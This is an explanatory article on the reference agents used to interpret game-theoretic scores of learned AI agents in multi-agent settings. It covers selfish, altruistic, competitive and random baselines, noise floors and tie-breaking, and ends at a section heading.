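# Reference agents for measuring the dispositions of AI agents in multi-agent environments

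## What it takes to measure a disposition

A reference agent is a simple program with a known decision rule. Researchers run it through the same environment as a trained AI system, called the learned agent, and compare their scores. The learned agent may be a policy that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or a language model that takes actions. In a multi-agent environment, several decision-makers act, and the outcome for each depends on what the others do. Researchers use the comparison to find out whether the learned agent tends to pursue its own payoff, give weight to the other agents' payoffs, or act erratically. Companies already let agents built on language models serve customers and write code. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect those agents to deal increasingly with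 agents that other organisations run.

Raw scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a language model cooperates with another player in 70 per cent of rounds. This is a realistic figure. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on 38 games, reports 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, pooled across ten cooperation games and all opponents. A model with such a score may give weight to the other player's earnings. It may instead pursue only its own points, and cooperate because the other player would otherwise retaliate. Or it may have misread the rules and be choosing an option for a reason unrelated to anyone's earnings.

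That last possibility is easy to overlook. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds of a cooperation game, and Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round. But the prompt named the cooperative option B, listed it first and asked for one letter in reply, so a model that habitually returned the first letter listed would have produced the same record. Affonso randomized the labels and their order, so such a habit would produce about 50 per cent cooperation, though other misreadings could still affect the results.

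### Disposition, behaviour and capability

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose one kind of action over another across a range of situations. Behaviour is only the choices made in the rounds that someone observed. A claim about a disposition also covers rounds that nobody has played yet, which makes it testable. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) study "propensities", which are much the same as dispositions. They pushed six families of language models towards tendencies such as risk aversion or its opposite, and estimated the strength of each tendency from one set of questions. The estimates predicted how the models behaved on other tasks.

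One of their examples shows why the definition needs a range of situations. An agent that prefers red has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads the agent to pick the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A wrong choice in the $101 case therefore shows that the agent prefers red, but shows almost nothing about how strong the preference is. Similarly, an experimenter can gauge an agent's generosity only by varying how much the agent must give up to be generous.

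A capability is what an agent can do, whether or not it tends to do it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives the example of an agent that is able to deceive but has little tendency to. Scores often reflect both capability and tendency. An agent that never exploits a trusting partner may be unwilling to, or it may not have worked out that doing so would benefit it. As part of a wider criticism of toy games, the Foundation warns against mistaking strategic incompetence for safety. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues addressed this problem by writing questions so easy that a wrong answer probably reflects a bias rather than a lack of skill. Small games have some of the same advantage, because finding the best move takes little arithmetic.

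"Selfish" and "altruist" are names for patterns of choice. Reid and colleagues use "plan" and "negotiate" in the same way, to describe agents' outputs and their effects without claiming that the system has humanlike understanding or intent.

### Three games

In this setting, several agents each choose an action, and each then receives a payoff, a number of points that depends on everyone's actions. Their interests partly conflict, which the literature calls a mixed-motive situation. If their interests coincided completely, a selfish agent and an altruistic one would make the same choices, and an observer couldn't tell them apart.

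The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the agent's own points come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, by 2 points if the other cooperates and by 1 point if the other defects. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. Any four payoffs ranked in the same order create the same conflict (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*). Gao and Raffo, for instance, awarded 4 points instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator.

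Suppose instead that the game lasts ten rounds, and that the partner cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. An agent that always cooperates gets 30. The highest possible total is 32, which an agent gets by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when the partner can no longer respond. So an agent with no interest in its partner's points will cooperate in nine of the ten rounds.

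A purely self-interested agent can produce the 70 per cent. Suppose it plays ten rounds with each of nine partners and knows how each one plays. Seven copy its moves, and two always cooperate. The agent cooperates nine times with each copier and never with the other two, so it cooperates in 63 of 90 rounds, or 70 per cent. A generous agent that intends to cooperate every time but slips in three rounds out of ten would average the same, as would an agent that chooses at random with a 70 per cent chance of cooperating.

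In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, say 100 points, between itself and another player, who has to accept. The second player cannot reward a gift or punish a refusal to give, so fear of retaliation cannot explain giving. Chan and colleagues add that this holds only if the divider understands that the two will not meet again. A divider that expects further dealings may give to earn goodwill, and one that has misread the instructions may give points away by accident.

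In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, had 616 people in Switzerland play a version with four players who have 20 units each. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so players get back 0.4 units for each unit they pay in. Each player ends with 32 units if all four pay in everything, and with 20 if nobody pays. If one player keeps everything while the other three pay in full, that player ends with 44 units and the others with 24 each. Contributing always costs the contributor and helps the group, and because players choose an amount, the game also measures how much they give up.

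### Yardstick and partner

One use of a reference agent in these games is to provide a score for comparison. It takes the learned agent's place and plays the same partners for the same number of rounds. Suppose a learned agent earns 30 points in ten rounds against the copying partner. That score means little until we compare it with those of two reference agents. A constant defector earns 14 points, and a payoff maximiser, which chooses whatever gives itself the highest expected payoff, earns 32. The learned agent's score is therefore near the most that any agent could earn there.

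When the reference agent serves as a partner, it interacts with the learned agent, and the experimenter observes how the learned agent responds. A fixed script follows the same rule with every system, so differences in the responses must come from the systems under test or from chance. Experimenters typically measure how often one move follows another. For example, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines forgivingness as the share of an opponent's defections that a player answers by cooperating on the next turn. One script can serve as both a partner and a reference point. Affonso played scripts against the language models and also used them as fixed points on a map of the models' written reasoning.

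Experiments with people show how much a well-chosen partner can reveal. Before their participants played the public goods game with one another, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had each of them play a round with three computerised group members that chose at random. The participants knew this, and knew that no other person would gain from their contributions. 82 per cent still contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the endowment, compared with about 47 per cent in the first round with real people. Most of the giving that would have looked like kindness in the human game therefore also occurred when no other person could benefit.

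Researchers still dispute how much human cooperation is confusion of this sort. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, attributed about half of cooperation to people who understood that they could gain by not contributing but contributed out of some form of kindness. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, arrived at a similar split by counting contributions to computer players as confusion, though they allowed that some participants may have wanted to save the experimenter money. More recently, Wang and colleagues gave participants a compulsory quiz and concluded that confusion cannot explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74 per cent of the participants in one of the two experiments still got another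 question about the game's incentives wrong. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with lighter instruction. The method matters more here than the exact share, because kindness towards a partner cannot explain cooperation when the partner cannot benefit.

### Human data and theoretical limits

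Researchers also judge learned agents against human players. Gao and Raffo did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed from round to round. Most of the models they tested showed no such drop. Microsoft's Phi Mini cooperated in 28.0 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 50.0 per cent when partners changed. The first figure is almost exactly the human rate with changing partners, so a reader who saw only those two numbers might call the model humanlike, even though its cooperation rose when partners changed and people's fell. The study is small, but any comparison that matches single rates without checking how they change between conditions carries the same risk.

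Comparing an agent with human data shows whether it behaves as people do, which is useful to know. The comparison is a poor guide to what the agent's behaviour means, because nobody knows what rule produces the human behaviour. If about half of human cooperation is a mistake, an agent that cooperates as often as people do may be reproducing their kindness, their mistakes or some of both.

The other common standard is the best and worst score that the rules permit, which can be calculated without an experiment. Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma yield between 0 and 50 points, but an agent can score 50 only by defecting in every round against a partner that always cooperates. The most any agent can score is 10 against a constant defector and 32 against the copier. An agent that scores 30 against the copier has 60 per cent of the theoretical maximum but 94 per cent of what a payoff maximiser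 earns against the same partner, and the second figure describes its performance far better. In larger environments, where working out the true maximum may be impractical, a reference agent at least provides a score that a known rule has reached.

### From a matching score to a disposition

The method compares a learned agent with a reference agent that follows a known rule. If the two get comparable scores in the same environment, the learned agent is taken to have a similar disposition.

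An experimenter can check the premises, though not always easily. "The same environment" has to cover partners, number of rounds and information as well as payoffs. When a game is presented as a story, its payoffs can also be uncertain. Chan and colleagues had crowdworkers and GPT-3-era language models write everyday versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that judges wrongly accepted as many as 85 per cent of the scenarios that lacked the game's structure. "Comparable" has to mean closer than luck would explain, which depends on the noise floor, the range of scores that an agent with no relevant disposition would produce in the same number of trials.

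The conclusion does not follow logically from the premises, and the copying partner provides a counterexample. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 points over ten rounds. An agent that cooperates for eight rounds and defects in the last two earns 24 points in the first eight, 5 in the ninth and 1 in the tenth, which also adds up to 30. The two agents get the same score even though only one of them defects at the end, which is the difference an evaluator would care about.

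The partner's total distinguishes the constant cooperator from the late defector, because the partner earns 30 points opposite the constant cooperator and 25 opposite the late defector. Changing the partner also distinguishes them. Against a script that always cooperates, the constant cooperator still earns 30 points, while the late defector earns 34. A payoff maximiser now faces no retaliation, so it defects throughout and earns 50.

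## The payoff maximiser and the altruist

At least three different programs fit the name "payoff maximiser", and at least four fit "altruist". In the same game, one of the three payoff maximisers may almost always cooperate while the other two never do. A claim that a learned agent scored like a selfish or an altruistic reference agent is therefore incomplete until the experimenter specifies which program the reference agent ran.

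### Three payoff maximisers

The simplest program picks the action with the highest expected payoff in the current round and ignores any effect on later rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this one-round maximiser always defects, whoever the partner is.

An equilibrium player works out its strategy from the rules of the game. It finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. It then plays its own part, regardless of its opponent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where both players know the number of rounds, its part is to defect every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the argument, which game theorists call backward induction. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. In the round before, both know that their choices won't change what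 happens in the last round, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A best responder takes the strategies of the partners present as given and picks whatever earns the most against them. Some partners, such as an unconditional cooperator or a random partner that tosses a coin each round, play without regard to the agent's earlier moves, so the best responder never cooperates with them. Over 20 rounds it earns 100 points from the unconditional cooperator and an average of 60 from the coin-tosser.

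The copying partner from the ten-round game, which game theorists call tit-for-tat, does react. Suppose the agent plays it for 20 rounds and knows both the number of rounds and the partner's rule. Cooperating earns the agent up to 2 points less in the current round than defecting would. But it also makes the partner cooperate in the next round instead of defecting, which gains the agent 3 points if it cooperates there (3 instead of 0) and 4 if it defects (5 instead of 1). Since the gain is always larger than the loss, the best responder cooperates in the first 19 rounds, or 95 per cent of them, and defects in the 20th. Its total is 19 × 3 + 5 = 62 points. A constant cooperator would earn 60, and a constant defector 5 + 19 = 24.

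The one-round maximiser and the equilibrium player therefore finish 38 points behind the best responder. The equilibrium player's strategy is sound against another equilibrium player but not against tit-for-tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports doubts about backward induction between real players. A slight chance that the partner is not a constant defector can make frequent cooperation rational. The argument also requires players to keep expecting defection after a long run of cooperation that the argument itself rules out. And people play long games of known length much as they play those of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

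When the length is open, the game has many equilibria. By the folk theorem, any share of mutual cooperation from none to all can occur in some equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. "The equilibrium player" therefore has no definite rate of cooperation until someone chooses an equilibrium. The best responder is the better selfish reference agent for experiments with scripted partners, whose rules the experimenter knows. From here on, "payoff maximiser" means the best responder.

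Its score still depends on what it knows about its partner. A learned agent usually has to find out how the partner plays, and it can lose many points doing so. Suppose an agent tests its partner by defecting in the first of 20 rounds and then cooperates until it has seen enough. If the partner is tit-for-tat, the agent gets 5 points, then 0, then 3 in each of 17 rounds, and 5 for defecting in the last round. Its total is 61, one point less than it would have earned without the test. If the partner is "grim", which defects in every round after the agent's first defection, the agent gets 5, then 0 in each of the two rounds it cooperates, and then 1 in each of the remaining 17, for a total of 22. An agent that knew this partner's rule from the start would have earned 62.

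An agent that tests its partners cautiously can miss chances to exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Adaptive Pavlov, a program that won a tournament in 2005 by playing tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent and then switching to the best reply. Because tit-for-tat never defects first, the program could not tell unconditional cooperators from other partners that never defect first, so it did not exploit them. A fully informed maximiser gives the upper limit on what any agent could earn, but a fairer comparison for a learned agent is a maximiser that starts with the same information.

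### The selfish rate of cooperation

Many experiments leave the end of the game uncertain, so that players can't plan a final defection. Suppose that after each round another one follows with probability *p*. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the agent's last one, which leaves three patterns to compare. Their expected totals are:

- always cooperate: 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3 / (1 − *p*)
- always defect: 5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*)
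- alternate, starting with a defection: 5 + 0 + 5*p*² + 0 + … = 5 / (1 − *p*²)

Steady cooperation earns more than steady defection when *p* is above 1/2, but it earns more than alternating only when 3(1 + *p*) is greater than 5, which means when *p* is above 2/3. When *p* is 2/3, a game lasts three rounds on average. Between 1/4 and 2/3 the payoff maximiser alternates, and below 1/4 it always defects. At *p* = 0.6, for example, alternating earns 7.81 points on average, steady cooperation 7.5 and steady defection 6.5.

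The payoff maximiser's rate of cooperation therefore varies with the partner and with the length of the game:

| Partner | Length of game | Share of rounds in which the maximiser cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | any | 0% |
| Coin-tosser | any | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 round | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 rounds, known | 90% |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 rounds, known | 95% |
| Tit-for-tat | uncertain, *p* = 0.6 | 37.5% |
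| Tit-for-tat | uncertain, *p* = 0.9 | 100% |

The selfish reference point depends on the partners, so an experimenter has to recalculate it whenever they change. A learned agent that cooperates in 95 per cent of rounds matches the maximiser exactly in a 20-round game with tit-for-tat, but with the coin-tosser it is almost as far from selfish play as possible.

Strategies written by language models show the same dependence. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for games of 1,000 rounds, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. ChatGPT-4o's "cooperative" strategies cooperated in almost every round with one another but in only 37 per cent of rounds with its "aggressive" ones. Most of them started by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat, so their cooperation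 was far from unconditional.

The payoffs in that experiment also show why an aggressive agent is a poor substitute for a selfish one. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned an average of 2.09 points per round against its cooperative strategies, while the cooperative strategies earned 3.00 against each other. With these cooperative partners, a payoff maximiser would have cooperated most of the time.

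### Four kinds of altruist

The pure altruist chooses whatever gives the others the highest expected payoff and ignores its own. The total-payoff maximiser maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, including its own. The payoff equaliser chooses whatever makes the payoffs most nearly equal. The unconditional cooperator always plays the action called "cooperate", without any calculation.

One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma barely distinguishes them. Cooperating gives a defecting partner 5 points instead of 1 and raises the pair's total from 2 to 5. It gives a cooperating partner 3 points instead of 0 and raises the total from 5 to 6. The pure altruist, the total-payoff maximiser and the unconditional cooperator therefore all cooperate, whatever they expect from the partner. Only the equaliser behaves differently, making the move it expects from its partner, because matching moves give both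 players the same payoff, either 1 point each or 3 points each.

The dictator game separates them much better, especially if the experimenter also varies what a gift is worth. Suppose the divider has 100 points, and each point given away reaches the other player as 1 point, 2 points or half a point. The agents give away these amounts:

| Agent | 1 point arrives as 1 | 1 point arrives as 2 | 1 point arrives as ½ |
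|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure altruist | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total-payoff maximiser | any amount | 100 | 0 |
| Payoff equaliser | 50 | 33⅓ | 66⅔ |

The unconditional cooperator is missing from the table because the dictator game has no action called "cooperate". The experimenter would have to decide whether cooperating means giving half, giving everything or giving anything at all, and that decision would determine the agent's position. The other three agents have objectives defined in terms of payoffs, so experimenters can use them in any game with payoffs.

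In a repeated game, even the pure altruist and the payoff maximiser can be hard to tell apart. Against tit-for-tat in a game known to last 20 rounds, the pure altruist cooperates in every round and the maximiser in all but the last. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using "altruism" only for an immediate sacrifice of one's own payoff for the benefit of the group.

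### When giving is wasteful

Suppose each of two agents can pay 2 points to deliver 1 point to the other. The agent's own payoff comes first:

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives** | −1, −1 | −2, 1 |
| **Agent keeps** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

A pure altruist gives, because the 2 points it loses do not count in its objective. Two pure altruists each lose 2 and receive 1, so both end at −1. Two payoff maximisers keep their points, and both end at 0. Two total-payoff maximisers do the same, because every gift lowers the total by 1.

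The pure altruists do badly even by their own objective. Each tries to maximise the other's payoff, but both finish with −1 when they could have had 0. For agents with this objective, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with giving in the place of defection, because each gift raises the recipient's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does, but both would have higher payoffs if neither gave. An evaluator who judged altruism by how well a group does would rank this pair below two selfish agents.

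Altruism can also worsen outcomes among agents that count their own costs. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied players who minimise a mixture of their own cost and everyone's total cost. They divided the total cost of the worst stable outcome, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, by the lowest possible total. In congestion games, such as drivers choosing between roads that slow down in proportion to traffic, the worst-case ratio is (5 + 4*w*) / (2 + *w*), where *w* is the weight on the total. It is 2.5 if all drivers are selfish and 3 if they all minimise only the total. In games where players share the cost of facilities, the worst-case ratio grows without limit as *w* approaches 1.

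Chen and colleagues explain that an altruistic player considers how changing its strategy would affect others. An altruistic driver may therefore stay on a route that a selfish driver would leave, which can make a bad arrangement stable. Their bounds on the best stable outcome improve with altruism, as do their bounds on the worst stable outcome in one simple class of congestion games. These results concern only the best and worst stable outcomes, so they don't imply that altruists usually do worse. But a group's total payoff doesn't prove whether the group is altruistic or selfish.

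### The altruism weight

A single formula connects the payoff maximiser with the pure altruist. The agent maximises

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × others' payoff,

where α, the altruism weight, is the share of the objective that goes to the others. At α = 0 the agent is a payoff maximiser and at α = 1 a pure altruist. At α = ½ it maximises half of the total, which leads to the same choices as maximising the total itself.

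An agent of this kind makes a sacrifice when α is greater than cost / (cost + benefit), where the cost is what the agent loses and the benefit is what the others gain. For single decisions in the games described so far, the thresholds are:

| Decision | Cost to the agent | Benefit to others | α above which the agent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a constant defector | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
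| Pay one unit into the four-player public pot | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| Cooperate with an unconditional cooperator | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Give one point in the dictator game | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pay 2 points to deliver 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

In a one-round game, an agent with α = 0.3 unexpectedly cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator, because by cooperating with the defector it gives up fewer points and its partner gains more. An observer might mistake this for confusion. One game also reveals little about an agent's α. Cooperating with an unconditional cooperator shows only that α is at least 0.4, so an agent that still gives its own points more weight than its partner's can make the same choice as a pure altruist. If the agent that cooperated then gives nothing in the dictator game, its α is between 0.4 and 0.5.

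The threshold depends on the payoffs as well as on which game is played. It falls from 0.40 to 0.25 if defecting against a cooperator brings 4 points, as in Gao and Raffo's experiment, instead of 5.

The formula does not cover the payoff equaliser, one of the altruists in the earlier list. In the dictator game, an agent with a fixed α gives everything if α is above the threshold and nothing if it is below. No value of α makes an even split strictly best.

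Researchers also write the weight in different ways, so the same number can describe different agents. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) compares four formulas from the literature, including the one given here. Chen and colleagues put their weight on everyone's total payoff, which includes the agent's own. Their "entirely altruistic" player, with a weight of 1, is therefore the total-payoff maximiser, which has an α of ½ here. Their weight of ½ corresponds to an α of ⅓. The conversion works only up to α = ½, because Chen and colleagues take altruism to mean giving others at most as much weight as oneself, which excludes the pure altruist.

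With more than two players, it also matters whether "others' payoff" is a sum or an average. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 225 language-model agents lived in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. A resident's payoff was highest, at 1, in a half-full neighbourhood, and fell to 0.8 at 40 per cent full and 0.9 at 60 per cent full. If a resident moves from a neighbourhood of 20 agents to one of 30, its payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.88, while the other residents lose a total of 1.36. The resident will stay if α is above about 0.06 when the formula uses the sum of the others' payoffs, but α must be above about 0.93 when it uses the average over all 224 others.

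Li and colleagues gave their models no such formula. They told each agent to consider both its own payoff and the group's, and let it decide how to trade them off. Unlike models such as o3-mini, which put their own payoff first by default, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and some others consistently put the group first even when this lowered their own payoff. Li and colleagues call these models "Altruistic Optimizers". But when a small personal loss prevents a much larger loss to the group, even an agent that gives the group's total only slight weight will accept the loss, so we can't infer from the label how much weight a model gives the group.

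### The competitor

A scale from selfish to altruistic leaves out agents that try to earn more than the others. The competitor maximises its own payoff minus the others' payoff. Given a choice between 5 points for each player and 4 for itself with 1 for the other, a payoff maximiser takes the first option, but the competitor takes the second because it ends up 3 points ahead. This choice gives both players less, so no α between 0 and 1 produces it. An experimenter who looked only at the agent's own earnings would mistake the competitor for a payoff maximiser that makes errors.

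The formula for α cannot represent the competitor, even with negative values, because the competitor's weight on others is exactly the negative of its weight on itself. The ratio α / (1 − α) approaches −1 as α becomes more negative but never reaches it. Angles avoid this problem. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses them to define characters for language models to play, following a psychological measure called social value orientation. At 0 degrees the agent maximises its own payoff, at 90 degrees the others' average payoff, and at −45 degrees its own payoff minus that average. The paper's "competitive" characters lie between about −12 and −45 degrees.

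Most standard games don't distinguish the competitor from the payoff maximiser. Both keep everything in the dictator game, and both always defect against a partner that ignores their moves. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to let them reduce the other player's payoff by giving up a little of their own, as in the choice between 5 and 4.

### Ties

The competitor's objective does not determine how it plays against tit-for-tat. If it defects in all 20 rounds, it earns 24 points and its partner earns 19. If it cooperates for 19 rounds and defects in the last, it earns 62 and its partner earns 57. It finishes 5 points ahead in both cases. Tit-for-tat answers each defection by defecting in the next round, so the competitor finishes ahead only if it defects in the last round. It is therefore indifferent between all strategies that end with a defection, and its rate of cooperation can be anything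 from 0 to 95 per cent.

Ties of this sort are common among reference agents. The total-payoff maximiser is indifferent between all divisions in the ordinary dictator game, because each adds up to 100. The pure altruist is indifferent between taking 10 points and taking nothing if the other player gets 5 either way. The payoff maximiser is indifferent between 5 points for both players and 5 for itself alone. If the program breaks ties by picking the first option in the list, the standard depends partly on the arbitrary order of the options.

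Each reference agent therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, which the experimenter should fix and report in advance. The rule could be a random choice among the tied options or a secondary objective. Setting α to 0.99 instead of 1 usually leaves a pure altruist's behaviour unchanged, except that it takes the free 10 points. Setting α to 0.01 instead of 0 makes a payoff maximiser let the other player have 5 points when that doesn't reduce its own payoff. A small adjustment doesn't help with the total-payoff maximiser in the dictator game, because it gives nothing at α = 0.49 and everything at α = 0.51. In that case, the experimenter should instead change what a gift is worth, so that the tie disappears.

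### Search and training

The best strategy against tit-for-tat can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic. In larger environments nobody can compute the best strategy by hand, so researchers have to approximate it by search or training.

A search program tries out possible actions in a simulation and compares the results. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) applies search to a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. Seven players compete for Europe and give orders to all their units at the same time. The paper's program, SearchBot, uses a neural network trained on 46,148 online games to imitate human players. On each turn, SearchBot considers only the orders that the network rates most likely. It simulates two or three further phases of movement, with the network choosing everyone's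 orders, then uses the network to estimate the final scores. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, shifting towards orders that would have done better. This approximates an equilibrium for the current turn, and SearchBot plays its own part of it.

Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which searches for the best reply on the assumption that the other players will follow the imitation network. The two programs are large-scale versions of the equilibrium player and the best responder, respectively. If the partners in a test are fixed and known, a program like BRBot is the natural choice of payoff maximiser.

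SearchBot is a strong player. It averaged 26.6 per cent of the available score in 116 games against people on a Diplomacy website, where an average player gets 14.3 per cent. But it only approximates a payoff maximiser, because it considers a shortlist of orders and plans only the current turn. With more than two players, its method is also guaranteed to reach only a weaker kind of equilibrium than a Nash equilibrium.

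For an altruist, an experimenter can run the same search with the weighted objective in place of the agent's score. This does not suit every environment. In the main system that Gray and colleagues used, the scores always add up to the same total, so an agent that maximises total payoff would be indifferent between all outcomes.

The alternative is to train the reference agent by reinforcement learning. The experimenter chooses α and rewards the agent with the weighted sum of its own and the others' payoffs. An agent trained against fixed partners learns approximately the best response to them. If the partners are also learning, the result depends on how they develop together, and it may not be the best response to the partners in the test. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments, includes "exploiters" trained for their own reward and prosocial agents trained for the group's.

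Two experimenters could train a "selfish" agent on the same payoffs and get opposite behaviour if they used different discount factors. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies rewards by this factor for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. In a repeated game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this has practically the same effect as a probability that the game will continue. With a discount factor of 0 per round, training produces the one-round maximiser. With 0.6, the agent that does best against tit-for-tat alternates between defecting and cooperating, and with anything above 2/3 it cooperates until the last round.

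Training can also fail. A supposed payoff maximiser that never discovers how to exploit its partner may look cooperative, and its score is a lower limit on what a real maximiser would earn. Experimenters can reduce this risk by training several agents from different starting points and keeping the one that scores highest on the chosen objective. They can also test the procedure on a game where the best possible score is known. An agent trained for its own payoff over 20 rounds with tit-for-tat should reach 62 points, and if it scores 60, it hasn't learned to defect in the last round.

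## The random chooser and the noise floor

The random chooser picks among the available actions at random, ignoring everyone's payoffs. Its score is what an agent with no objective gets in that environment. An evaluator needs this baseline before calling a learned agent even mildly generous or selfish.

But a program can choose at random in several ways. Suppose a dictator with 100 points has four options, in this order: give 50, keep everything, keep everything and apologise, keep everything and explain why. Four possible reference agents would give with very different frequency:

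| Reference agent | Share of trials in which it gives 50 |
|---|---|
| Uniform over actions | 25% |
| Uniform over outcomes | 50% |
| Matched to a learned agent that gives in 70% of trials | 70% |
| Always takes the first option | 100% |

Choosing uniformly over actions is the easiest rule to program and what most people mean by "random". Its result depends on how many actions the menu lists for each outcome. If the menu left out the apology and the explanation, the same program would choose to give in 50 per cent of trials instead of 25, although the possible payoffs would be the same. Choosing uniformly over outcomes avoids this, because the three ways of keeping everything count as one. But the experimenter then has to decide which outcomes differ, and someone who thinks an apology matters to the recipient would count keeping everything with an apology as a separate outcome.

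The floor also depends on which options the experimenter counts as generous. If the menu runs from 0 to 100 points in steps of 10, a uniform chooser gives something in 91 per cent of trials, at least half in 55 per cent and everything in 9 per cent. A score of 80 per cent is therefore below the floor if any gift counts as generous, but well above it if only gifts of half or more count.

The matched chooser copies how often the learned agent takes each action but ignores the circumstances. It shows whether the agent responds to anything, but it can't help to interpret the overall rate, which is the same by construction. Suppose an agent's partner tosses a coin to choose its moves, and the agent cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds after the partner cooperates and 50 per cent after it defects, an average of 70 per cent. A matched chooser would cooperate about 70 per cent of the time in both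 cases. If the partner ignores the agent's moves, the experimenter can produce a matched chooser by shuffling the agent's recorded moves. If the partner reacts, the matched chooser has to play its own games, because different moves would have drawn different replies.

A program that always takes the first option doesn't choose at random, but it ignores payoffs just as the uniform chooser does. Language models are prone to the same behaviour, which could explain why Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated in Gao and Raffo's experiment. Moving the generous option from the start of the list to the end changes the program's rate of giving from 100 per cent to zero. If the experimenter shuffles the options before every trial, the program has the same floor as the uniform chooser.

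### The width of the noise floor

A coin-tosser cooperates half the time on average, but the rate varies between runs, so the noise floor is a range. Fewer than one in five runs of 20 choices contain exactly ten cooperative ones. For *n* independent choices, each cooperative with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the cooperation rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 per cent of runs fall within two standard deviations of the average. Halving the width of this range takes four times as many choices. For a coin-tosser, the range is roughly 28 to 72 per cent with 20 choices and 45 to 55 per cent with 400.

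A model that cooperates in 14 of 20 rounds, or 70 per cent, is thus within the range expected of a coin-tosser, but one that cooperates at the same rate over 400 rounds, 280 times in all, is far outside the range for that many rounds. Testing many models makes it more likely that at least one will fall outside the range by chance. If 25 coin-tossers each make 20 choices, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them cooperates fewer than six times or more than 14 times.

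The matched chooser's gap also varies from run to run. The agent that cooperated in 90 per cent of rounds after cooperation and 50 per cent after defection has a gap of 40 percentage points. Over 20 rounds, a matched chooser's gap would be within about 40 points of zero in 95 per cent of runs, so the evidence is borderline. Over 400 rounds, its gap would rarely exceed 9 points in either direction.

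These ranges assume that every choice is independent, but choices within one game usually aren't. A language model typically has the earlier rounds in its prompt and may repeat what it did before. A partner that retaliates also makes later rounds depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent plays 20 games of 20 rounds, tossing a coin at the start of each game to pick the move it will make in every round. That gives 400 rounds but only 20 independent choices, so the range is 28 to 72 per cent instead of 45 to 55.

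Most cases lie in between. If *m* rounds of a game have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the variance of the cooperation rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Consider an agent that starts each 20-round game with a coin toss and then repeats its previous move nine times out of ten. The average correlation is about 0.32, so the factor is about 7, and the agent's 400 rounds carry as much information as 57 independent ones. The range for its cooperation rate is 37 to 63 per cent.

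The simplest precaution is to treat each game as one observation and check how much the rate varies from game to game. When the score is in points, an experimenter can run the random chooser through the whole environment many times and find the range containing the middle 95 per cent of its scores. This accounts for reactive partners without a formula.

### Variation between reruns

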